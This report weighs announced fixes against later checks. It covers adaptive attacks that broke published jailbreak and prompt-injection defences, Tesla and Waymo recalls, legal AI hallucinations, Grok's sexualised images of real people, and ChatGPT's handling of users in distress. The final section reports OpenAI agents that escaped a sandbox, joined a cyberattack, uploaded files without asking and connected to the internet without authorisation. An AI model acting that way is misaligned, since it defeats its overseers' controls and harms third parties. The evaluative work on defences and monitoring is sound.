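After these results, more developers ran adaptive tests on their own defences. Florian Tramèr, Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Madry retested 13 newer defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The developers had tried to test them adaptively, but all 13 failed the retest. A developer's own adaptive test is better evidence than a static one, but the developer may have attacked the defence less skilfully than an outsider would.

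### Defences for language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, face two main kinds of attack. In a *jailbreak*, a user gets the model to help with something its developer wants it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model acts for the attacker. Prompt injection is especially dangerous for *agents*, models that can send messages, change files or take other actions for a user.

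Qiusi Zhan and colleagues retested eight defences against prompt injection in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) and bypassed all of them. Munirathinam (2026) reports in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that the attacks succeeded more than half the time against each defence.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published a larger retest of 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. The team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which need such defences themselves. They used several automated methods and a contest with more than 500 participants, and they checked the successful attacks by hand in case the scoring was faulty. They broke all 12 defences, most with success rates above 90 percent, although the original papers had mostly reported rates close to zero.

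| Type of defence | How it should work | Result of the adaptive tests |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions (3 defences) | Extra text tells the model what to trust or refuse | Over 95% of attacks succeeded against all three |
| Training on known attacks (3) | The model learns from examples of attacks | 96% to 100% succeeded |
| Separate detectors (4) | A second program screens what the model reads or writes | Over 90% succeeded against three, 71% against the fourth |
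| Hidden checks (2) | A secret test reveals whether outside text has taken control | 95% succeeded against one, and the testers bypassed the other in every case |

Results for two of the defences in the first row, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, depended heavily on the test. Spotlighting marks parts of the text so that the model can tell which to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. When Nasr and colleagues ran a standard set of static attacks, as few as 1 percent succeeded. Adaptive attacks on the same tasks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both defences.

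Attackers do not always need to know how a defence works. Against one of the hidden checks, an automated attack succeeded 76 percent of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge. Human contestants collectively succeeded in every one of a selected group of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent of them. A defence that passes an automated adaptive test may therefore still fail against people.

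Munirathinam, who develops an open-source prompt injection detector, published a similar result for one of his own methods. The method caught 19 of 20 attacks before they were adapted to it and none of the 20 afterwards. The test was small, but few developers report a result this bad for their own work.

### Retests in 2026

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences that Nasr and colleagues had also tested, so adding the two counts would count those defences twice. For each defence, the paper recorded the success rate of the most effective attack. On one small model, the average of these rates rose from 21.7 percent in static tests to 41.8 percent in adaptive ones. On another, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

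The static tests covered 420 cases, but the adaptive tests covered only 40, all drawn from cases that were already vulnerable. That selection may explain some of the increase in attack success. Even so, the adaptive rates were much lower than those Nasr and colleagues found for most of the same defences. The two teams used different models and attacks, and the success rate in a retest depends on the tester's skill and resources as well as on the defence.

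Defences for agents that browse the web also had high failure rates in a retest, but most had given little protection to begin with. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 defence set-ups on agents that see only screenshots, and 11 on agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92 percent of the time on average for both types. But static attacks had already succeeded about 90 percent of the time against agents with no defence, and most of the defences hardly lowered that figure. Only a few had blocked many static attacks. The clearest case of lost protection was a detector called SnapGuard, where adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 15.9 to 80.6 percent on one type of agent and from 24.3 to 78.3 percent on the other.

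Zhang and colleagues ran all these agents on one small model, which also replaced the original model in one of the defences. A stronger model might have done better. Rebuilding a defence always involves choices like these, so its developer can reasonably ask whether the testers defeated the original or a weaker copy.

Zhang and colleagues also counted false alarms. Many retests leave these out, but a detector that blocks almost everything will do well in any test that contains only attacks. One defence interrupted the agent in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages. The researchers then retrained another detector on their own attack pages. The success rate of static attacks against one type of agent fell from 87 percent to zero, but the detector now flagged 76.7 percent of harmless pop-ups, up from 1.1 percent.

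*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models acting as agents, without adding a published defence. The team, which included staff from the AI search company Perplexity, used 1,024 tasks containing prompt injections, most of them found on real websites. In their original wording, the injections succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00 percent of tasks, depending on the model. After adaptation, they succeeded on 30.66 to 95.41 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate with the original wording, but its rate after adaptation was 65.23 percent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate after adaptation, although three other models had lower rates than its 2.05 percent with the original wording.

 

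Part of the increase comes from repeated attempts, because the static figure allows one attempt per task, while the adapted figure counts an attack as successful if any of up to 64 attempts worked. Adapted attacks succeeded on 40.57 percent of tasks when they tried to change what Claude Sonnet 5 told the user, but on 7.90 percent when they tried to make it change something, such as a file. Chen and colleagues did not run the adaptive test on the newest models in their study, such as GPT-6 Astra.

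### Defences that held

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an automated attacker could extract three secrets, such as an access code, from a language model. The attacker made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds and learned from the replies. Five defences failed after 39 to 277 rounds. Four of them relied on the model to follow security instructions, and the fifth screened incoming messages.

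Deep and colleagues report that an *output filter* allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The filter is ordinary program code that checks each reply and blocks it if it contains text from the hidden instructions. They describe 15,000 as the total for six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would be 30,000, but it matches the three runs that used the filter alone.

The result is limited because the filter and the program that scored the attacks both looked for exact matches. Both could have missed a secret that the model revealed in code or spelled out letter by letter, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. An output filter also needs a list of what to block, so it can protect a known password but cannot determine whether an agent should send a particular email. The lead researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

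Combining weaker defences also helped. With every defence except the output filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted something, but never a complete secret. Munirathinam found that his full set of detectors caught all 20 attacks that had fooled one of them. Those attacks targeted a single detector, though, and an attacker targeting the whole set might have done better. Nasr and colleagues got past several detectors used together.

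He and colleagues also built a defence, which trains the model to check whether each action serves the user's request. None of six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded more than 10 percent of the time, and the average success rates on two models were 2.92 and 3.75 percent. These are good results, but they come from the defence's developers, as did the results for the 13 image defences that later failed.

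### What the counts leave out

Testers usually choose which defences to retest. Nasr and colleagues wanted a range of techniques, and Tramèr and colleagues wanted useful teaching examples. Researchers may also prefer targets that look weak, and they have less reason to publish an attack that didn't work. The nine defences from the 2018 conference come closest to a complete group, so the 7 of 9 result is a better guide than the 12 of 12 result to how often such defences fail.

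Many of the developers had not claimed to solve the problem. An academic paper typically reports how often certain attacks succeeded in a certain test, and that figure can remain true after someone invents a better attack. The researchers behind two of the defences that Zhang and colleagues retested had themselves reported little or no protection, so it would be unfair to count those defences as failed claims of a solution. The memory makers did claim a solution, because they sold products to the public as free of the fault.

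A successful laboratory attack also does not show that a flaw will cause harm in use. The 2025 Rowhammer tests flipped bits on every module, but SC Media reports that an attack on another user's encryption keys was possible on 73 percent of them, and one method of gaining administrator rights on 33 percent. Google notes that an attacker would need detailed knowledge of the particular memory system. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They still think detectors are worth using against unsophisticated attackers.

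The injections that Chen and colleagues collected from real websites succeeded on at most 4 percent of tasks in their original form. For someone using one of those agents today, that may be a better guide to the immediate risk than the 95 percent reached after the researchers adapted the attacks. That would change if real attackers began revising their instructions as persistently.

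## Automated driving: software recalls checked on the road

Cars that partly or wholly drive themselves provide evidence of how a fix performs in ordinary use, which a laboratory cannot. They run on public roads, where crashes and traffic offences leave records, and American law requires their makers to report safety defects and say how they will correct them.

### How a recall works when the repair is a download

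Carmakers can often send a repair for a software fault over the internet, so the owner doesn't have to visit a dealer. The legal steps are the same as for a faulty brake. The maker files a defect report with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that describes the defect, the vehicles affected and the remedy. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), for example, lists 2,031,220 cars, all of them estimated to have the defect. The maker then reports each quarter how many vehicles it has repaired.

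NHTSA has often already been investigating when a maker files a recall. It begins with a preliminary evaluation, which it can upgrade to a more detailed engineering analysis. After the recall, it can open a *recall query*, an investigation into whether the remedy works. The agency can demand data from the maker and test repaired cars, and the query can lead to a new or wider recall. Opening a query means the agency has found reasons to doubt the remedy, but it does not establish that the remedy has failed.

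### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver has to keep watching the road and take over when necessary. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises an investigation into whether the system did enough to make drivers do that. The agency reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and set aside 489, for reasons such as missing data or another driver being at fault. The remaining 467 included at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

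Tesla filed the recall on December 12, 2023, after about two months of meetings with NHTSA. It stated that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". But Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and acted to resolve the investigation, according to the chronology in its filing, reproduced by AutoInformed.

The software update made five changes:

- Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with one pull of the control instead of two. With this setting, a driver who overrode the steering by accident would switch off the cruise control as well, and the car would slow down noticeably as a warning.
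- Away from highways, the car demanded more attention from the driver when approaching traffic controls.
- It monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost the use of Autopilot for a week.
- On two models, the warning text became larger and moved higher up the screen.

On April 25, 2024, about four and a half months after the filing, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the update, with no recorded injuries. NHTSA's letter to Tesla the next month, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), sorts the 20 crashes into the same three types the agency had used for the earlier crashes.

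| Type of crash | Earlier investigation (467) | After the update (20) |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| The driver lost control on a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| The driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

The mix of crashes hardly changed, so the update did not eliminate any of the three types. It may still have made all three less common, since the percentages would stay the same if each type fell by the same proportion. With only 20 crashes, the close match is also partly luck.

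NHTSA's tests provide more direct evidence. When its engineers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The one-pull setting was off by default in cars that received the update, and a driver could change it while driving. Tesla had adjusted the sensitivity of one of the new attention checks after releasing it. It had also issued separate updates to reduce skids on wet roads and certain high-speed collisions in turn lanes, and NHTSA wanted to know why these were not part of the recall.

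Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the letter showed that the recall had done little to solve Autopilot's problems. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* quotes him saying that Tesla had tried "the least possible remedy to see what they could get away with". The letter gives good reasons to think parts of the remedy were weak, but much less evidence about Tesla's motives. NHTSA described its crash analysis and tests as preliminary.

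NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8 percent, by January 2026. That is well above the average completion rate in NHTSA's report to Congress on vehicle recalls, but it measures only how well Tesla delivered the software. It also counts cars whose owners never turned on the one-pull setting.

Comparing crashes per million miles on Autopilot before and after the update would show whether it made driving safer. NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage needed to do this, monthly from January 2021 and weekly after the recall, split between cars with and without the update. It opened the query without those figures, so it could not yet calculate a rate from the 20 crashes.

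As of early December 2026, more than two and a half years later, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result, and the query is probably still open. Crashes have continued. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a 2024 Model Y that left a highway in Missouri. In a partly redacted filing, Tesla stated that driver assistance was engaged. A single crash cannot show whether such crashes have become rarer.

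The 20 crashes don't refute Tesla's claim, because the company had promised more controls and warnings and never said that misuse would stop. But a driver who took "recall completed" to mean that NHTSA was satisfied with the repair would have been wrong within five months.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On September 22, 2025, a driverless taxi run by Waymo failed to stay stopped for a school bus in Atlanta, and NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17.

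The fault was in software that Waymo had released on August 20, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. A car might slow down or stop for a school bus at first and then drive on. Waymo began installing a corrected version on November 5 and wrote to the Austin school district in Texas the same day to reassure it about the software. Waymo finished updating the affected cars on November 17.

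On November 20 the district told Waymo that it had documented 19 violations. Five of them happened after the letter of November 5, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Four days later Topka, an NHTSA official, asked Waymo whether it had done so and whether it had fixed the software (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

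On December 5, Waymo said it would file a recall. It also made its strongest claim about the fix, that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Waymo filed the recall on December 10, covering 3,067 vehicles. Every car already had the new software by then, so the recall was mostly paperwork.

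Another Waymo had passed a school bus in Austin on December 1. A district official told Fox Business that this incident showed the changes "did not resolve the issue" (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*). The district then lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot to test two of its cars for four hours. Two or three more violations followed, according to the trade magazine School Transportation News. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations in total by mid-January.

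The Washington Times (2025) reported at least three violations between November 17 and early December, when the total stood at 20. Four more followed by mid-January, so at most 17 violations came before the update and at least seven after it. The earlier ones fell within about 13 weeks of school and the later ones within five or six, allowing for holidays, so the rough rate in both periods was a little over one a week. The numbers are small, and Waymo's cars may have driven more miles in Austin in the later period, but the district's records show no sign that the November update solved the problem.

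According to Education Week (2026), the NTSB, which can recommend changes but doesn't order recalls, opened its own investigation on January 23, 2026. It is looking into an incident on January 12 and similar ones, including one two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

At least one of the later violations may have had a different cause. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes a robotaxi that stopped behind a bus in Austin, received help from a human operator in Michigan, and then drove past while the stop arms were still out. If the operator gave the car bad advice, better driving software might not have prevented the violation. The November update would still be an incomplete fix in that case, because the danger to children getting off the bus is the same.

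On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA knew of had happened after November 17, 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The article also repeats the Austin district's figure of 19 violations, but that figure dates from three days after Waymo finished the update, so it provides almost no evidence of whether the update worked.

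The fact that most of the counted incidents came after the update is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the period after the update was much longer than the period before it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there were 40 incidents in the 13 school weeks before the update and 60 in the 35 school weeks after it. Most would have come after the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen from about 3.1 to 1.7. The real totals are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing.

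Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March". If so, later changes may have fixed the problem that the November update did not. But not every violation leads to a citation. NHTSA's filing lists only eight citations from the Austin district, which had recorded three times as many violations by January. The months since March also include the summer holidays.

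In December 2025 the company also pointed to its wider record, saying its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). That figure matters a great deal for deciding whether robotaxis should be on the road, but it cannot show that the school bus fix worked, because a car can pass a stopped bus many times without hitting anyone. The reports of these violations describe no injured children, although in one case a student was crossing the street as the car moved off. In a separate incident in January, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

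The seven or more violations after November 17 disprove Waymo's claim that the update had resolved the problem, since every affected car had the new software by then. They do not disprove its claim to be better than human drivers, which Waymo had presented only as a belief. Testing that claim would require knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after some had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). On November 30, Rivers reported that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes (2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The June fix would have failed only if the cars that entered those lanes already had it and the same fault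 was responsible.

### Filings, dates and bus cameras

Outsiders can judge these two claims better than most because Tesla and Waymo each had to name a defect, count the vehicles and describe a remedy. A company that announces a fix in a blog post can describe the fault vaguely and stop mentioning it later. After the recalls, NHTSA could also reopen the matter through a recall query, a procedure that regulators in other fields could copy.

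The remedy is also easy to date, because Waymo updated its whole affected fleet in 12 days. Nearly every incident therefore falls clearly before or after the fix. With an ordinary recall, investigators first have to find out whether the crashed car had been repaired. But such a fast update soon leaves no unrepaired cars for comparison, and anything else that changed that winter, such as the number of robotaxis in Austin, could also affect the incident count.

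People outside the companies checked the fixes. Cameras on Austin's school buses filmed the violations, and NHTSA ran its own tests on Teslas. The school district wanted Waymo off the streets at school times and was considering legal action, but video of a car passing an extended stop arm leaves little room for bias. Without those cameras, the public would know much less about what happened after Waymo's update, because NHTSA's fuller count is confidential.

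## Chatbots and AI laboratories: announced fixes and what later checks found

Chatbot makers often announce fixes in advertisements, blog posts or social media posts, without anything like a carmaker's recall filing. To check a fix, researchers and journalists usually have to get the product and test it themselves. When a company uses a system only internally, the public mostly depends on the company's own account.

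### Legal research tools

Language models sometimes make false statements that sound plausible, which developers call *hallucinations*. These are a serious problem for lawyers, because courts expect every case cited in a brief to exist. In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. By then, companies that sell legal databases were releasing AI research tools, which they advertised as far more reliable than a general chatbot. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) collected the companies' claims and tested three of the tools.

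| Company | Claim | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Casetext, later part of Thomson Reuters | Its assistant "does not make up facts" | "It cannot happen" |
| LexisNexis | Its tool delivers "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" | "It cannot happen", but only for linked citations |
| Thomson Reuters, 2023 | "We avoid [hallucinations] by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw" | "We have fixed it" |
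| Thomson Reuters, February 2024 | Its method "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" | "We have reduced it", by almost everything |

The fix behind these claims was *retrieval-augmented generation*. The tool searches a legal database for documents that match the question, then gives them to a language model along with the question. The model can work from the text of a real case instead of what it retained in training. According to Magesh and colleagues, none of the companies had published evidence of how well this worked.

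The method can go wrong at either step. The search may return a case that uses the right words but comes from the wrong jurisdiction, or one that a higher court has since overturned. The model may also misread a relevant case. When someone asked LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it named and linked to a real case that a different judge had decided.

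For the main test, the researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly in advance, so they could not later choose questions based on the results. Eighty were general legal questions, some from bar exam preparation, and 70 concerned recent changes in the law or differences between courts. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and the last 22 contained a mistaken premise that a good answer would correct. The researchers typed the questions into each tool by hand and read the answers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. They counted refusals and answers without citations as incomplete.

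The three legal tools hallucinated in 17 to 33 percent of their answers. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, had the highest rate and answered 42 percent of the questions correctly. Lexis+ AI was near the bottom of the range and answered 65 percent correctly. Ask Practical Law AI, a more limited Thomson Reuters product, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent of the questions. With 202 questions, chance alone could shift these error rates by five or six points either way.

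All three tools did better than GPT-4, the general OpenAI model the team tested for comparison, so a claim only to have reduced hallucinations would have been true. The claims of "nearly zero" hallucinations and of avoiding them were both wrong by a wide margin.

LexisNexis's claim is harder to judge, because the company could say it had promised only that the links would lead to real documents. It took roughly that position in 2024, when it wrote that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". On that reading, the citation in the answer about Judge Wilgarten was hallucination-free. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool could then pass by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, in every answer. A lawyer who saw "100% hallucination-free" in an advertisement would probably have expected the cited case to support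 the answer.

Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, so the researchers' first results covered only Ask Practical Law AI. The company objected that this was the wrong product for general legal research, then gave the team access to the Westlaw tool. That tool answered more questions correctly than Ask Practical Law AI but hallucinated almost twice as often. Mike Dahn, who ran Westlaw's product management, had meanwhile written that in the company's own tests the tool was about 90 percent accurate on the kinds of questions customers ask, which would still leave about one answer in ten wrong. Thomson Reuters did not publish those tests in a form that outsiders could repeat.

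Dahn had a point about the mix of questions, since lawyers may ask about imaginary legal rules less often than the researchers did. But the 22 questions with a mistaken premise cannot account for all the hallucinations. Even if every tool had hallucinated on all 22, leaving them out would cut the lowest rate from 17 percent to about 7 percent and the highest from 33 percent to about 25 percent. The 70 questions about recent or local law could also have raised the rates, but lawyers ordinarily research such questions.

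The team finished its work on the first two tools in April 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI soon afterwards. The results disprove what the companies said about those versions when they sold them, but they don't show how often the current versions make mistakes.

### Grok's pictures of real people

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own app and a public account on Musk's social network, X, where users can ask it to create or alter pictures. In the summer of 2025, xAI added an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. By early January 2026, people were using Grok to make pictures that appeared to undress women and, in some cases, children.

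X restricted Grok's image feature twice within a week. On January 9 it began telling users they needed a paid subscription to make pictures on X, but the separate app still let people make them without one, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On January 14 X made the much stronger claim that it had "implemented technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It said this applied to paying users too.

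The claim was strong, but it covered only "the Grok account", which posts publicly on X. For other ways of using Grok, X promised restrictions only in places where such pictures were illegal, and it did not say which places those were. Many people would have missed the distinction. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, described the measures simply as a way to prevent the chatbot from undressing images of real people.

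Reuters (2026) tested Grok by having nine reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, give it fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and ask for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. The reporters invented stories in which the person in the photograph was a friend, a colleague or a stranger who had not agreed. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the full results.

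Between January 14 and 16, Grok produced a sexualised picture in response to 45 of 55 requests (82 percent). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporter had said that the person pictured was especially vulnerable, and in 17 that the picture would be used to degrade them. The reporters asked xAI for comment and then tried again on January 27 and 28, when Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests (67 percent).

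The second round is the better test of the fix because the first began on the day of the announcement, when X might not have finished making the change. Two weeks was plenty of time to finish it. xAI did not say whether it had changed Grok again between the rounds. The fall from 82 to 67 percent may reflect such a change, but with so few requests it could also be chance. Some of the refusals may not have been deliberate, since Grok sometimes returned a general error or a picture of someone else, and it described a request as inappropriate only seven times.

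Reuters also gave the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which refused them all. This rules out the excuse that no chatbot could reliably tell such requests from harmless ones. The reporters did not ask any chatbot for full nudity or explicit sex, so the test provides no evidence on whether Grok would have produced either.

Reuters found that Grok's public account was no longer producing such pictures in the same numbers, so X's claim was largely true if read narrowly. Most of the public would have read it more broadly, and in that sense the fix was incomplete, because someone could make the same picture in the chatbot and share it anywhere.

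Desmarais (2026) describes a second check, in which a think tank found that an overwhelming majority of the Grok content it examined in mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. This is weaker evidence against the claim because X had not promised to stop making adult pictures of imaginary people, and a count of nude pictures does not measure how many show a real person who objected.

xAI repeatedly answered detailed questions from Reuters with "Legacy Media Lies" and did not dispute the counts or explain what the restrictions covered.

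Some governments acted on the announcement before Reuters published its test. According to the copy of the Reuters report carried by LexisNexis, the Philippines and Malaysia lifted their blocks on Grok, and the British media regulator, Ofcom, called the changes "a welcome development" but kept its investigation of X open. The European Commission promised to assess the changes carefully and announced its own investigation on January 26. Neither Ofcom nor the Commission had reached a decision when Reuters published its results. A lawyer told Reuters that a company in xAI's position could face large fines in Britain if it had failed to police its tools properly. Another lawyer said that in the United States, individual states were more likely to act than the federal government.

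### ChatGPT and users in mental distress

On October 14, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He said it had now "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would safely relax the restrictions in most cases. To mitigate a problem is to reduce it, not necessarily to solve it, but Altman gave the improvement as a reason to loosen a safeguard, which implies that he considered the remaining risk acceptable.

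He gave no figures. OpenAI published some on October 27 in a post called *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that in a given week, 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent had a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represent roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

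The fix was a new version of GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had released it on October 3 after consulting more than 170 clinicians. The company compared it with the August version on test conversations it had chosen for their difficulty. An automated grader judged how often each version answered as OpenAI wanted.

| Subject of the conversation | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
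| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI also estimated that unsatisfactory answers in everyday use had fallen by 65 to 80 percent. In a separate comparison, clinicians read more than 1,800 answers and found that the new model gave 39 to 52 percent fewer poor ones than GPT-4o, an older model that many customers still used. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so these results depend partly on who was judging.

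These figures support the conclusion that the chatbot's answers had improved a good deal, but the new version still fell short on 9 percent of the hard conversations about suicide. That 9 percent should not be multiplied by 1.2 million people, because the test conversations were much harder than typical ones. OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and built the grader. The test measured the quality of answers, not what happened to the people who received them. Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety work at OpenAI, argued in *The New York Times* that the public should not have to take the company's word. He asked it to publish such figures regularly, which would show whether the problem was shrinking.

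On the day of Altman's post, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that GPT-5 had given harmful answers to 63 of 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs, compared with 52 for GPT-4o. OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect its October changes, and that the group had used the model through a service for programmers instead of through ChatGPT. Both objections are fair. The result is a reason to doubt OpenAI's earlier assurances about GPT-5, but it is not evidence about the October version.

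In a more relevant test, published at the end of November, experts from King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK worked with *The Guardian* and posed as people with various mental health problems in conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot gave some sensible advice on milder problems, but in other conversations it missed signs of danger and went along with delusions. OpenAI said it was working with mental health experts and would keep improving the model's responses. The test shows that serious failures could still happen. But it used only a handful of invented characters and included no matching conversations with the older version, so it cannot show how often the failures happened or whether they had become rarer.

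The lawsuits mostly concern earlier models. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide that April sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. In November, seven more suits, four of them over suicides, accused the company of releasing GPT-4o too soon. All of these deaths came before the October version of GPT-5, so the allegations are not evidence that the fix failed. If true, they show how serious the original problem was.

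A suit filed in January 2026 is different because it concerns a Colorado man who died within about three weeks of Altman's post. His mother alleges that GPT-4o, which OpenAI still offered to paying customers, had encouraged his suicide. If she is right, the death would be evidence against Altman's broader statement about ChatGPT, which did not exclude customers who had stayed with the older model, but not against the new version of GPT-5, which he was not using. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, which reduced the gap between what it had fixed and what people were using but also made the October claim harder to test as Altman originally made it.

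The best evidence for Altman's claim therefore comes from his own company, and the evidence against it is a small role-playing exercise and an allegation that a court would have to examine. Deciding the matter would require a count of harm among comparable users before and after the change, which neither side has.

### OpenAI's research safeguards

AI companies also announce fixes to the systems in which they train and test unreleased models. In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment meant to keep them off the internet, and hundreds took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20 and later paused some of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026).

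On August 18, OpenAI described its changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It now required stronger isolation for programs that run code written by a model, and it had added controls between its riskier work and the internet. It had also extended its monitoring to more of its training and testing. The monitoring system checked a model's internal activity for signs of trouble, then passed suspicious cases to other automated systems for closer review. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff could not rule out a false alarm in another 30 minutes, it expected them to pause the activity. The company estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

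OpenAI wrote in the announcement that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements, and that many tests of its Astra model would stay on hold until they met the new standard. It did not say that it had solved the problem, and it called alignment, or keeping capable systems behaving as people intend, a challenge for the whole field. Most of the post belongs in the weakest category of claim, "we have taken steps". OpenAI made a stronger claim about its new network controls, which it said it had designed so that a breach of one program or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet.

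Some news coverage was less precise than these careful statements. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that the company "would pause" some training. OpenAI's post described the two-week pause in the past tense, though the company's largest planned training run and much of its work on Astra were still on hold. Readers of the news story could have thought that work to secure the systems was about to begin, when OpenAI said it was already under way.

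OpenAI was blunter the following month, when it said that the industry had not solved alignment. Constantin (2026) took the headline *Not solved* from that statement. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, dated September 16, set out how the company would disclose cases of models behaving in ways it had not intended, and the company published six. In one, an agent had uploaded files to the internet without asking the user.

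Four days later, an agent in one of OpenAI's tests connected to the internet without authorisation. OpenAI reported the incident that Friday and said it had "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions". It stopped running its most capable models and paused their training for the second time in less than three months. It said it would confirm that it had closed the gap and have testers attack the system again before resuming.

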